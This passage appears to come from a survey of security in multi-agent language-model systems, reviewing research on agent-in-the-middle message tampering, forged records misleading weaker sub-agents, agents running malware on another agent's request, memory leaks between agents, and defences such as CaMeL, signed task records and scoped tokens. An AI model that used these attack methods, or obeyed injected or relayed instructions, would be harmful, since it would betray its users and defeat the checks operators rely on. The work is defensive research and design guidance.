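Even if every agent is honest, an attacker may be able to change the messages agents send each other. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that these messages typically lack cryptographic authentication. Agents often identify each other by their roles in the conversation, which an attacker can imitate.

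In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an "agent-in-the-middle" attack, in which the attacker interferes with the messages to a single agent. The attacker uses a separate language model that reads the intercepted messages, judges how well its earlier instructions worked and writes new ones for the victim. The victim's replies then influence the other agents. The attacker does not alter any agent's model, role or tools.

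The researchers built teams of GPT-4o agents in AutoGen and Camel, another framework. They arranged the agents in a chain, in a tree, with every agent connected to every other, or with random connections. The attacker had one of three goals. On multiple-choice questions, the team had to give an answer four letters away from the one it had chosen, such as E instead of A. On programming tasks, it had to add a function called "safety_check" that scanned the names of the user's files. On both, the attacker could instead try to make the team refuse to help. These are the success rates for AutoGen:

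| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | All connected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Extra function in MBPP programming tasks | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| Refusal in biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal in MBPP programming tasks | 85.9% | 74.1% | 87.8% | 65.8% |

Agents that discussed their work often resisted a plainly wrong answer but rarely objected to an extra function with a reassuring name. In a chain, no agent other than the victim sees the original message, so none can contradict the victim.

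The victim's position mattered too. When all the agents were connected, interfering with the second to speak produced wrong biology answers 43.9% of the time. Interfering with the third, which spoke last, raised this to 95.3%, perhaps because no agent spoke afterwards to correct the mistake. More persuasive instructions, with claims of expertise and stronger demands, also worked better. Some figures in the paper differ between tables, so small differences between arrangements mean little.

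The researchers then tried to plant the same function in programs written by MetaGPT and ChatDev. The attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of MetaGPT's tasks, depending on the victim and the type of task. It succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of ChatDev's tasks when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never when it was the chief executive or the chief product officer.

He and colleagues attribute those zeros to ChatDev's rules, which give each phase a fixed goal and output. A phase that must produce a decision about the product leaves little room for an attacker to insert code. This is encouraging evidence for restricting what each exchange can produce, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could corrupt the product decision.

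The experiments did not use A2A, and they gave the attacker access to the messages from the start. They show how much damage an interceptor could do, not how easily one could gain that access. A2A's required encryption should stop an outsider on the network from reading or changing messages between two agents. But encryption protects a message only until the next machine decrypts it. If two companies' agents communicate through a shared gateway that decrypts their messages, an attacker who controls the gateway could still change them.

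### What a signed card proves

Card signatures use a private and a public key, like the message signatures proposed for FIPA. The provider converts the card to a standard form before signing it, and the client does the same before checking the signature, so that differences in layout do not make a genuine signature fail.

Checking a card's signature is reliable only if the client uses the right public key. The signature can include the web address of that key, so an impostor could sign a forged card with a new key and supply the address of the matching public key. The signature would be mathematically valid, so the client also has to confirm that the key belongs to the company named on the card, for example by keeping its own list of trusted keys. The specification allows such a list but does not require one.

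A signature checked with the right key stops impostors and tampering but, as with FIPA messages, it does not make the contents true or safe. Einstein's owner could sign the sentence recommending Einstein, and a provider could sign a card full of hidden commands. Unit 42 recommends signed cards but concedes that they do not help when an attacker has taken over a trusted agent. It also claims that they create a tamper-evident record of all interactions, but this overstates their effect because the signature covers only the card, not the later conversation.

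Agents could also sign each message. This would expose any changes an agent in the middle made, but it would not have stopped the share purchase. The research assistant could have signed every request with its own key, proving that it had asked for the shares but not that the user wanted them. Identity is separate from permission, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) observes that an agent can authenticate perfectly and still have access to far more than its task needs.

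### Confirmation outside the conversation

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided the request reaches the user through a channel that no language model can influence. The software would pause before buying the shares and display a fixed form or send a notification to the user's phone. Ordinary code should fill in the form from the actual order. If the finance assistant wrote the explanation, the research assistant might cause it to describe the purchase as a fee for the news.

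A user who had asked only for news would probably reject an order for ten shares. Requiring approval for such actions would not have protected the conversation history, because the finance assistant revealed it by answering questions, without using any tool that would normally need approval. Asking the user to approve every outgoing message would cover these answers too, but few people would read every message carefully.

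A2A has an "authorization required" status, which an agent can use to pause a task until it gets permission. The specification allows the client to pass the request to a person, another agent or a service, or to handle it directly, so the status does not guarantee that a person decides. Designers who want human approval have to build that rule into the client.

AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, is based on more pessimistic assumptions. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and every agent as a potential attacker. A payment authorisation must refer to a single checkout, so a thief cannot use it for an unrelated purchase. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the compiler, in which a permission identifies exactly what its holder may use.

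### Keeping a session on its subject

Unit 42's other main proposal is to record the purpose of the user's request when a session begins and compare each of the remote agent's instructions with it. If the conversation moves too far from that purpose, the client ends the session. Unit 42 did not report testing this defence.

It might well have stopped the share purchase, since buying shares is different from summarising news. The questions in the other demonstration are harder to catch. A research assistant could plausibly ask which companies the user has invested in so that it can choose relevant news. Each question could fit the subject even though the answers together revealed the whole portfolio. Jha and colleagues found that attackers could similarly evade checks for control-flow hijacking by making a harmful step look useful for the task.

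A stricter rule would limit what the client can send, whatever the subject. For a market briefing, the finance assistant could send a topic and a date range, and software could block anything else. If the research assistant asked a question, the software would show it to the user instead of letting the model answer. This would be slower when the question was genuine.

The designers could also have a separate agent communicate with the research assistant, and give that agent no trading tools and no access to the earlier conversation. It could then not reveal the portfolio or buy shares, however convincing the research assistant's requests were. It could still bring back a false news report, and the user might then decide to buy the shares.

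## Strong agents that delegate to weaker ones

A leading agent that resists manipulation does not guarantee that the whole system does. The leading agent usually makes the final decision, but it may receive only what its sub-agents report, and cheaper models often do the reading. Designers who give the finance assistant a strong model may therefore be wrong to expect it to detect a false report from another agent.

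Designers have good reasons to delegate to weaker agents. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends controlling costs by sending tasks to faster, cheaper models such as Haiku. According to Wang and Mannby, a cheaper model often costs a tenth as much per token, the unit of text that models process. If sub-agents handled 90% of a job's tokens at that price, the bill would fall by 81%. Another benefit Anthropic lists is that sub-agents keep exploration out of the main conversation, but this means the orchestrator may never see the documents behind its answer.

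### A forged record among genuine ones

Wang and Mannby tested the assumption with 180 facts from fictional stories that could not have been in any model's training data. In one story, Kessa Lorn designed the Velra compact and Kessa Cole surveyed a nearby road. The system had to search a store of files and identify which of the two designed the compact.

The researchers planted one or more forged files supporting the wrong answer alongside the genuine record. Each forgery had two signs that a careful reader could notice: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. They counted a "harmful revision" only when a system that had answered correctly without the forgery gave the attacker's answer after the forgery was added.

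In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the sub-agent was GPT-5.6-terra. The researchers also wrote a small harness to try more pairs of models. The forgeries in the table are a senior archivist's note claiming that someone had misread the record, several sources repeating the false claim, and a combination of techniques.

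| System and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1/180 (0.6%) | 22/180 (12.2%) | 20/180 (11.1%) | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, combination | 1/180 (0.6%) | 136/180 (75.6%) | 75/180 (41.7%) | 0/180 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0/180 | 58/180 (32.2%) | 44/180 (24.4%) | 1/180 (0.6%) |
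| Researchers' harness, repeated claim | 0/540 | Not tested | 553/900 (61.4%) | 11/540 (2.0%) |

With the archivist's note, each product was almost as easy to fool as its weaker model. With the combination, Claude Code was fooled much less often than Haiku, so the claim that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is too strong. But Claude Code was still fooled about 75 times as often as Opus 5 alone.

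### Ruling out delegation as the cause

Delegation might cause errors simply because a summary leaves things out. To check this, Wang and Mannby had the same orchestrators delegate work on a store with no forgery, and found no harmful revisions in 180 facts in either product. The equal sub-agents in the last column are a second control, showing that delegation did little harm when the sub-agent reading the store was as careful as the orchestrator.

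The size of the effect also depended on the sub-agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator, the rate was 2% when the sub-agent was another Opus 4.6, 54% with GPT-4o mini and 82% with gpt-oss-20b. Orchestrators asked their sub-agents for a summary, whereas a model working alone had to choose between two names. The researchers could remove this difference only in their own harness, where they could give both the same wording.

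Orchestrators were also more likely to accept a false report when it came as a sub-agent's result (85% of the time) than when the identical text came as a message from another agent (46%).

Some of the harm came from what the sub-agent left out. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing origin details every time, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned them. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report lacked this warning (64%) and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%). The orchestrator was also at fault, since it sometimes ignored the warning. With the archivist's note, leaving out the warning made no clear difference.

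Showing the original record to the agent that makes the decision removes much of the problem. In a simulated chain, an attacker misled a worker, which reported to one of five other models. Those models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases, but made no errors in 780 trials when they also received the original record. In a test with real files, making the sub-agent quote the original record cut harmful revisions from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. Merely warning that the store might be unreliable cut them to 1 in 40, but the difference is too small to show which defence works better. A designer could have ordinary code attach the original record to every report, so the sub-agent could not leave it out.

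### How far one kind of task can carry the claim

The contrast in the table depends on which forgery was used. When the forged file was an official-looking correction notice, Opus 5 working alone failed on 17% of the facts and GPT-5.6-sol on 96%. When the forgery lacked the two telltale signs, both failed almost every time. A strong model that does its own reading is therefore not necessarily safe. Delegation does the most damage when the weaker model misses a forgery that the strong model would have noticed.

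A designer also can't identify the weakest agent from prices or general test scores. In a simulated comparison of 18 models, GPT-5.6-sol always gave up a correct answer when it saw a forged document, but never when another agent merely contradicted it. Llama-3.3-70B, a much older model, gave up correct answers 5% of the time when it saw the document and 13% of the time when the other agent contradicted it. Across the 18 models, those that resisted one kind of deception tended to be worse at resisting the other.

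The experiment also tested false facts rather than dangerous actions. Every system tested resisted a file that openly gave instructions. The effect reappeared in smaller tests with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive, but not in a code repository, where one quick search could check the claim. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate. In Claude Code, they did this by removing the orchestrator's file tools. In ordinary use, the orchestrator could have opened the record itself, though nothing would have required it to.

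The results are good evidence that a weak reader can undo a strong model's caution when the strong model relies on the reader's reports. They don't measure how often Claude Code or Codex fails in everyday programming.

### Requests from other agents

A sub-agent can also mislead by asking for something. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 17 models would install malware on the computer they were running on. They delivered the same command in three ways:

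- **Directly.** An agent received text containing the command and had to judge whether it was malicious, then run it if it seemed safe. Seven models ran it (41.2%).
- **In a document.** An agent found the command hidden in a file while answering an ordinary question. Nine models ran it (52.9%).
- **Through another agent.** One agent read the file and asked a second agent to carry out the command. Fourteen models ran it (82.4%).

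The percentages are shares of models, not of attempts, so a single model changes the result by almost six points. At least eight models refused the direct command but obeyed the other agent, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. The paper's tables are inconsistent on whether Llama 3 8B ran the direct command.

Lupinacci and colleagues concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. But they told the agent in the direct test to look for malicious content, while they told the second agent in the last test that other agents would call on it to complete operations. This difference in prompting, rather than trust, may explain some of the gap in results.

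The gap looks much smaller in a fuller version of the paper. The researchers tried six versions of the attack on each of 18 models. The direct command worked on 17 models (94.4%), and the request from another agent worked on all 18. Direct commands had seemed safer partly because the first test used only one version.

All these models date from July 2025 or earlier. In Wang and Mannby's simulations, newer models such as Claude Opus 5 never abandoned a correct answer on another agent's word alone. That is encouraging, but disbelieving a claim is different from refusing to run a program. Even if an agent refuses, the orchestrator can give the job to another agent, as happened in some of Triedman and colleagues' runs.

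The agents' tools also affected whether the attack succeeded, independently of trust. When Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models only a tool for testing network connections, the attack through another agent failed on all three because the second agent passed the tool only a network address. When they used a file-search tool that could also start other programs, the attack succeeded on all three. They summarise the fault as "capability implies permission". *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that one agent's message should be a limited contribution, not an unchecked command to the others.

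### Tasks that pass from hop to hop

Some systems have no leading agent. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems in which each agent does the part of a task it can handle, then chooses another agent to do the rest. Each such step is called a hop. The agents may belong to different owners.

At each hop, the agent sees the task, the work completed so far, the work it has to do or pass on, and the skills that other agents advertise. It can't see their memories or the messages between them. Nobody has a complete plan, because the agents create it as they go.

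The researchers tested teams of four on puzzles in which each agent held facts that the others needed. They made one agent malicious and tried 13 attacks, including these:

| What the malicious agent does | GPT-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% wrong answers | 100% wrong answers |
| Tells an honest agent to give a false answer | 86% wrong answers | 91% wrong answers |
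| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% wrong answers | 86% wrong answers |
| Pads the task with useless text | 7.7 times the input tokens | 1.5 times |
| Makes itself the coordinator | 2.7 times the running time | 3.2 times |
| Asks another agent for its memories of past tasks | 94% of relevant memories leaked | 55% leaked |

These figures cover only runs that reached the malicious agent, which were about 70% of the runs with GPT-6.1-sol. The wrong-answer rates also leave out puzzles that the team got wrong without an attacker. Qwen's team solved only 38% of the puzzles, so its rates are based on roughly 20 runs each.

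Strong honest agents did help against false intermediate results. The GPT-6.1-sol team still reached the right answer more than half the time. But GPT-6.1-sol also disclosed more of its memories than Qwen, which refused requests for them more often.

The defence proposed by Laws and colleagues is a signed record that travels with the task. The user signs the original request, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs its own step and adds a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous message. If anyone changes an earlier message, its hash no longer matches, and the next agent can reject the task. The checks take a tiny fraction of the time the language models need.

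This stopped four of the 13 attacks as they happened: rewriting the task, tampering with completed work, padding the task and taking over as coordinator. The other nine don't break the protocol's rules, since an agent can validly sign a false answer. For these, a language model identified the responsible agent from the record afterwards.

Across all 13 attacks, the culprit was among the accused 98% of the time. Average precision was 83%, because a broken signature or fingerprint implicates both the sender and the receiver. The researchers told the model that exactly one agent was malicious, so they did not measure how often it would accuse an agent after an honest run. They also assumed that malicious agents do not work together. Even a correct accusation comes too late to recover a leaked memory, and limiting what an agent can do in the first place requires restricted credentials.

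### Why testing each agent cannot certify the system

Suppose a company adds two agents to its office assistant. A personnel agent can read salary files but can't send anything outside the company. A supplier agent can email outsiders but can't open company files. A tester orders each one to leak the salaries, and neither can. The designers then let the two exchange messages. Although both test results were correct and neither agent has changed, the personnel agent can now give the salaries to the supplier agent, which can email them to a stranger.

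Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with an equally small example. Let *r* be the ability to read the salaries, *s* the ability to send email outside and *f* the forbidden leak, which requires both *r* and *s*. If cl(*A*) is everything that a system can do when it starts with the abilities in *A*, then:

- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}
- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}

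Neither agent can reach *f* alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Software can calculate cl(*A*) quickly, but someone must first list the abilities, how they combine and which results are forbidden. Spera's company has a provisional patent on a method for doing this, but the proof is short enough for readers to check.

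The forged record exposes a different gap in testing. Opus 5 passed when it read the files itself, but as an orchestrator it received Haiku's summaries instead. Its earlier score did not apply to those summaries, even though no agent had gained a new ability.

Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical, because ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. Designers can instead test the system as they have connected it, and repeat the tests whenever they add a connection or swap in a cheaper model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test for behaviour that emerges between agents even when each agent has passed its own evaluation.

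Researchers often don't test whether the connections between agents are to blame. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of attacks that could also have been run on a single agent, and only six included such a test. For the salary leak, the tester can repeat the order with the connection between the two agents removed. If the leak stops, the designers can keep both agents and have ordinary code block salary data from crossing that connection.

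## Threat lists and design patterns for today's agent systems

A company can test an agent system only after building at least part of it. Before that, a designer in 2026 can consult threat lists, which describe known or expected kinds of attack, and design patterns, which are reusable structures that block some of those attacks. Neither is a full design method like Secure Tropos, in which designers start with what an organisation needs and can trace each protection back to one of the organisation's rules. A threat list starts with attacks, so a designer can learn from it that somebody might forge an approval, but still has to find out who is entitled to approve an invoice.

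### OWASP's lists

In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, which it presents as a starting point for builders and defenders. The right-hand column below applies the ten risks to the office assistant.

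| Risk | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | A sentence in an email changes what the assistant is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | The file agent deletes purchase orders while tidying a folder |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A sub-agent uses the finance director's access to read salaries |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | An update to an invoice scanner contains malicious code |
| Unexpected code execution | The file agent runs a program hidden in a spreadsheet |
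| Memory poisoning | A false note about a supplier affects payments weeks later |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message orders a payment |
| Cascading failures | One wrong exchange rate spreads to hundreds of payments |
| Exploiting people's trust in agents | An employee approves a fraud because the assistant explains it confidently |
| Rogue agents | An agent deletes backups to save money |

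OWASP (2025) described the advice as based on real attacks. One example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract company data by sending a single email, without anyone clicking anything.

The categories help designers remember threats but are less useful for choosing a fix. OWASP lists session smuggling, which Unit 42 had described about two months earlier, under insecure communication. That category might lead a designer to authenticate every message, which would not have stopped the share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration.

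OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) comes closer to a method. Threat modelling means using a description of a system to work out who might attack it, how, and what would stop them. The guide applies OWASP's wider catalogue of agent threats to multi-agent systems, using a framework called MAESTRO that divides a system into seven layers, from the language model to the surrounding community of agents. Designers look for threats within each layer and for attacks that cross layers. Unlike a top-ten list, this requires them to describe their own system.

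The guide appeared in April 2025. By August, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) had compared the guide's threats with those in multi-agent research and suggested further categories. It also distinguishes a verifier, which only judges other agents' work, from a refiner, which changes it. An attacker who controls a verifier can get a bad payment approved, while one who controls a refiner can alter a legitimate payment.

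### Government guidance

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on 1 May 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, sorts the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

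The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a hypothetical purchasing agent. To avoid delays, a company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record the actions of a trusted agent.

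The agencies recommend separate roles for an orchestrator, a reader and an "actuator" that carries out actions. Delegated authority should expire. Software should check permissions at every call, because an attacker can exploit an approval stored at start-up. Designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This advice is weaker, because agents that all read the same forged invoice may all accept it.

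ASD's ACSC and its partners also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the office assistant's payment agent. But the same document describes controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval, which would be useful to a company that wants an agent to make payments despite this advice.

The agencies recommend OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, for threat modelling. But they warn that existing lists focus on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. The OWASP list they name in this warning is an older one for language-model applications, and they include the agentic Top 10 only under further reading.

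They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers can apply before a system is built. The engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, then diagram which components control which others. For each command, they ask when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be dangerous, and what could cause that. For the command "pay", one dangerous case is a payment before approval, and one cause is an orchestrator acting on a false summary. Because the analysis starts from the company's own losses, it can reveal faults that are not yet on any threat list.

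A designer's options for handling a threat also depend on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems shared by several under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can rebuild its own mail reader, but if it uses a credit agency's agent, it may be able to change only how its own system interacts with that agent.

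### How much of the problem the guidance covers

In March 2026, researchers published a comparison of 16 security frameworks, counting OWASP's agentic documents as one. They gathered technical descriptions of multi-agent systems, used generative AI to derive possible threats from them, and had domain experts validate the results, which yielded 193 threats in nine categories. For each threat, a framework scored 1 if it gave minimal guidance, 2 if it gave moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 if it gave a direct, specific countermeasure. "Coverage" is the share of threats for which a framework scored at least 2.

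| Framework | Coverage |
|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic documents | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department's toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% |
| ATFAA/SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services researchers | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% |
| US Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines | 6.2% |

The worst-covered category was non-determinism, with an average score of 1.231 across the frameworks. An agent can act differently on the same request, so it may pass a test once and fail it the next time. Data leakage came next at 1.340, then the exploitation of trust between agents at 1.369. The best-covered category, memory poisoning, averaged only 1.578.

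The coverage figures count indirect guidance, so they make coverage look stronger than it is. OWASP's documents gave a direct countermeasure for only 28 of the 193 threats, or 14.5%. But the study's summary understates coverage when it states that no framework covers a majority of any category. OWASP's documents cover 65.3% of all the threats, so they must cover more than half of at least one category.

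The total also depends on how finely the researchers divided each subject. They split injection into seven threats and non-determinism into 34, so non-determinism adds almost five times as much to the total. One of the five threats that no framework addresses is a catch-all for "other" risks from trust between agents, for which specific advice is hardly possible. Another entry describes a design fault that involves no attacker, in which an imaginary company's 45 support agents send customers round in circles at a cost of $1.84 million a year.

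The frameworks are also not equally comparable. OWASP's entry combines five documents, whereas another is a single information sheet about protecting data, and several others predate today's agents. The researchers acknowledge that their threats are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed ones. Their ranking is a reasonable argument for consulting OWASP first, but covering 65.3% of a list of possible threats does not reduce a team's risk by the same percentage.

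### Patterns that assume the model will be fooled

In June 2025, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and other organisations described six design patterns against prompt injection. They accepted that an attacker's text may sometimes fool a language model. Their principle was that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. Three of the patterns show the range:

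- **Choosing from fixed actions.** The model matches the user's request to an action that developers wrote in advance, such as "resend my payslip". It never sees the result, so text in the result cannot influence its next choice. The agent can do nothing that its developers did not foresee.
- **Planning before reading.** The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email a summary to Sam, a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the summary but cannot add a second recipient.
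- **Separating the reader from the actor.** One model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Another chooses the tool calls but never sees the text, and refers to it only by a label such as "document 1".

The office assistant does not follow the third pattern, even though its mail reader cannot pay anyone. The orchestrator reads the mail reader's summary, so an attacker's sentence can still reach the component that chooses actions. The government agencies' separate roles have the same gap unless designers also restrict what the reader can pass on.

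### Applying the third pattern to invoices

With the pattern in place, the morning's invoices would go through these steps:

1. An employee asks the assistant to pay the invoices that have arrived.
2. The orchestrator's model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a plan to extract, check and pay each invoice.
3. The mail reader's model, which has no tools, reads one email and fills in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount.
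4. Ordinary code rejects the form if a field has the wrong type, then stores it as "invoice 1". The orchestrator sees only this label.
5. Ordinary code compares the stored values with the purchase order, looks for a manager's approval in the company's records and checks that nobody has paid the invoice before.
6. If everything matches, the payment agent's code pays the bank account in the supplier register. Otherwise the software shows the original email to an employee.

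The pattern takes some abilities away from attackers and some from honest suppliers.

| Email | Result |
|---|---|
| A stranger claims that the finance director has approved an invoice | The form has no field for approval, so the claim goes no further |
| A stranger asks for copies of other suppliers' invoices | The mail reader cannot send anything, and the orchestrator never sees the request |
| A fraudster gives a new bank account for a real supplier | The money goes to the account on file |
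| A real supplier gives a new bank account | The assistant cannot use it until an employee updates the register |
| A real supplier offers to take half now and half next month | The assistant cannot accept, because nobody planned for instalments |

A false number can still get through. Someone who knows the details of a real, approved order could send a forged invoice for it before the goods arrive. The company might then pay too early, though it would pay the real supplier.

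### CaMeL and the origin of each value

A correct plan can also use the wrong data. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Dana's latest email, but a fraudster wrote that email in Dana's name. The orchestrator follows its plan exactly and sends the contract to the fraudster.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, addresses this fault. Besides separating the reader from the actor, it attaches tags to every value in the planning model's program, recording where the value came from and who may read it. When the program combines two values *a* and *b* into a new value *c*, the new value keeps both histories and the stricter limits:

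- sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)
- readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

If finance and personnel may read one file, and finance and sales may read another, only finance may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the tags with a policy. A policy could block sending the contract to anyone who lacks permission to read it, so the fraudster's address would fail the check even though the plan was correct. A policy for payments could accept only account numbers from the supplier register.

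CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, the same term used for the references Hardy recommended. In both designs, ordinary software can check whether an action is authorized without trusting the program that requests it.

Somebody has to write the policies, and data escapes if they are too loose. If they are too strict, the software asks for permission so often that the user stops reading the requests. The tags can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a payment's status to "urgent" whenever an email mentions a deadline. The word "urgent" comes from the trusted program, but the email's sender decides whether it applies. The software also has to tag the result of such a condition, which marks more values as untrusted and blocks more harmless actions.

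CaMeL also does not ensure that the text it processes is true. If an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the summary may repeat the supplier's lies.

### Protection and lost usefulness

AgentDojo is a set of everyday tasks for an agent with tools. CaMeL completed 77% of them with its security guarantees in force, while an unprotected agent completed 84%.

CaMeL reduced performance more in the 2026 tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who put it into each agent in a team. Even the two strongest models scored an average of about 13 percentage points lower on industrial tasks, although almost none of the prepared attacks had worked on them without CaMeL.

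A company that uses agents only to search public documents might reasonably rely on a strong model's own resistance to attacks. For payments, a fixed limit on what any email can make an agent do matters more than a low success rate for prewritten attacks, because real attackers can adapt.

Simpler defences also let some attacks through. Microsoft researchers inserted special characters throughout outside text so that a model could recognise it as data, which cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% in their experiments. At a 2% rate, a stranger who sent 100 emails would have an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. This defence can make the mail reader more accurate, but it should not be the only protection for the bank account.

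### Whether teams use the lists

Most of the evidence that this guidance is used comes from its publisher, OWASP, which reported that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and others now refer to its agentic threats and countermeasures or build them into products (OWASP, 2025). OWASP also offers code samples and FinBot, a practice system for people learning to attack and defend agents. The reported use suggests that large suppliers know the material, but it doesn't show how many design teams consult it before building or whether they change anything as a result.

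There is even less evidence that the lists reduce faults. The March 2026 comparison scored the contents of the documents and did not examine systems whose designers had read them. In a direct test, several teams would design the same assistant, half of them using a list, and outsiders would attack all the results. No such experiment seems to have been published.

A company could gather some evidence of its own by recording, for each fault an outside tester finds, whether the fault was on the team's list, whether anyone had noticed it there, and whether the planned repair would have worked. The team would need to improve the list if the fault was missing from it, or change the design if they had marked the fault as solved.

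## Enforcing permissions outside the language model

Because a threat list can leave out the attack that eventually works, designers can instead assume that an attacker may control any agent's model, and have ordinary code decide what each agent may do. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) turn this assumption into a test in which the attacker writes everything the model produces. A system passes if the agent still can't exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, if a credential stolen from it is useless elsewhere, and if its actions leave a record of who was responsible. This approach tracks whose authority an agent is using, whereas CaMeL tracks where data came from.

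### One payment from request to tool

Many agent systems use a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. A task token is a more limited credential that is signed, expires quickly, and permits only named actions for one task. A program called a broker issues and checks these tokens.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to pay invoice 318, for 420 euros, from a paper supplier. In a design like Dantuluri and Sundi's, the request could go through these steps:

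1. **Issue.** The employee logs in. The broker looks up the purchase order and gives the orchestrator a token to read invoice 318 and pay up to 420 euros into the supplier's account on file. The token expires in 15 minutes.
2. **Narrow.** The orchestrator asks the broker for a token for each sub-agent. The mail reader's token permits only reading the invoice, and the payment agent's permits only the payment. The broker ties each token to the program that will use it.
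3. **Check.** The payment agent's call to the bank goes through the broker. The broker checks the token's signature, expiry time and holder, and compares the payee and amount with what the token permits. No language model takes part.
4. **Record.** The broker logs the payment and the chain of delegation behind it, from the employee to the orchestrator to the payment agent.
5. **Revoke.** If the employee cancels the task, the broker invalidates the orchestrator's token and every token derived from it.

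Permissions can shrink at each step but never grow:

payment agent's permissions ⊆ orchestrator's permissions ⊆ employee's permissions

An instruction in the invoice to send 9,000 euros to a new account may fool both the mail reader and the orchestrator, but neither can get a token for that payment. This protection works only if the broker takes the payee and amount from the company's own records, not from the mail reader's summary. Revocation can't recall money that has already left the bank.

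### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi consider four kinds of attack on delegation. An attacker may turn an agent into a confused deputy, steal a token and use it from another program, inject text that gets an agent to acquire or use permissions its task doesn't need, or take over a sub-agent that holds too much authority.

They derived eight requirements from these threats. The last column below shows their judgment of how fully the July 2026 version of MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, met each requirement by default.

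| Requirement | In the office assistant | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every permission leads back to an employee | Partial |
| Narrowing | A sub-agent never gets more authority than the orchestrator has | No |
| Credentials tied to their holder | Another program cannot use the payment agent's token | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire within minutes | Yes |
| Key rotation | The system regularly replaces its secret keys | Partial |
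| Revocation | A cancelled token soon stops working everywhere | Partial |
| Complete audit record | Nobody can secretly alter the log of payments | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary code decides whether a payment goes ahead | Partial |

They first built a "default runtime" to represent common practice. It gave the first agent one broad bearer token, passed the same token to every sub-agent and tool, and let the model decide which actions were acceptable. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the runtime met none of the eight requirements. The result illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how many real systems work this way.

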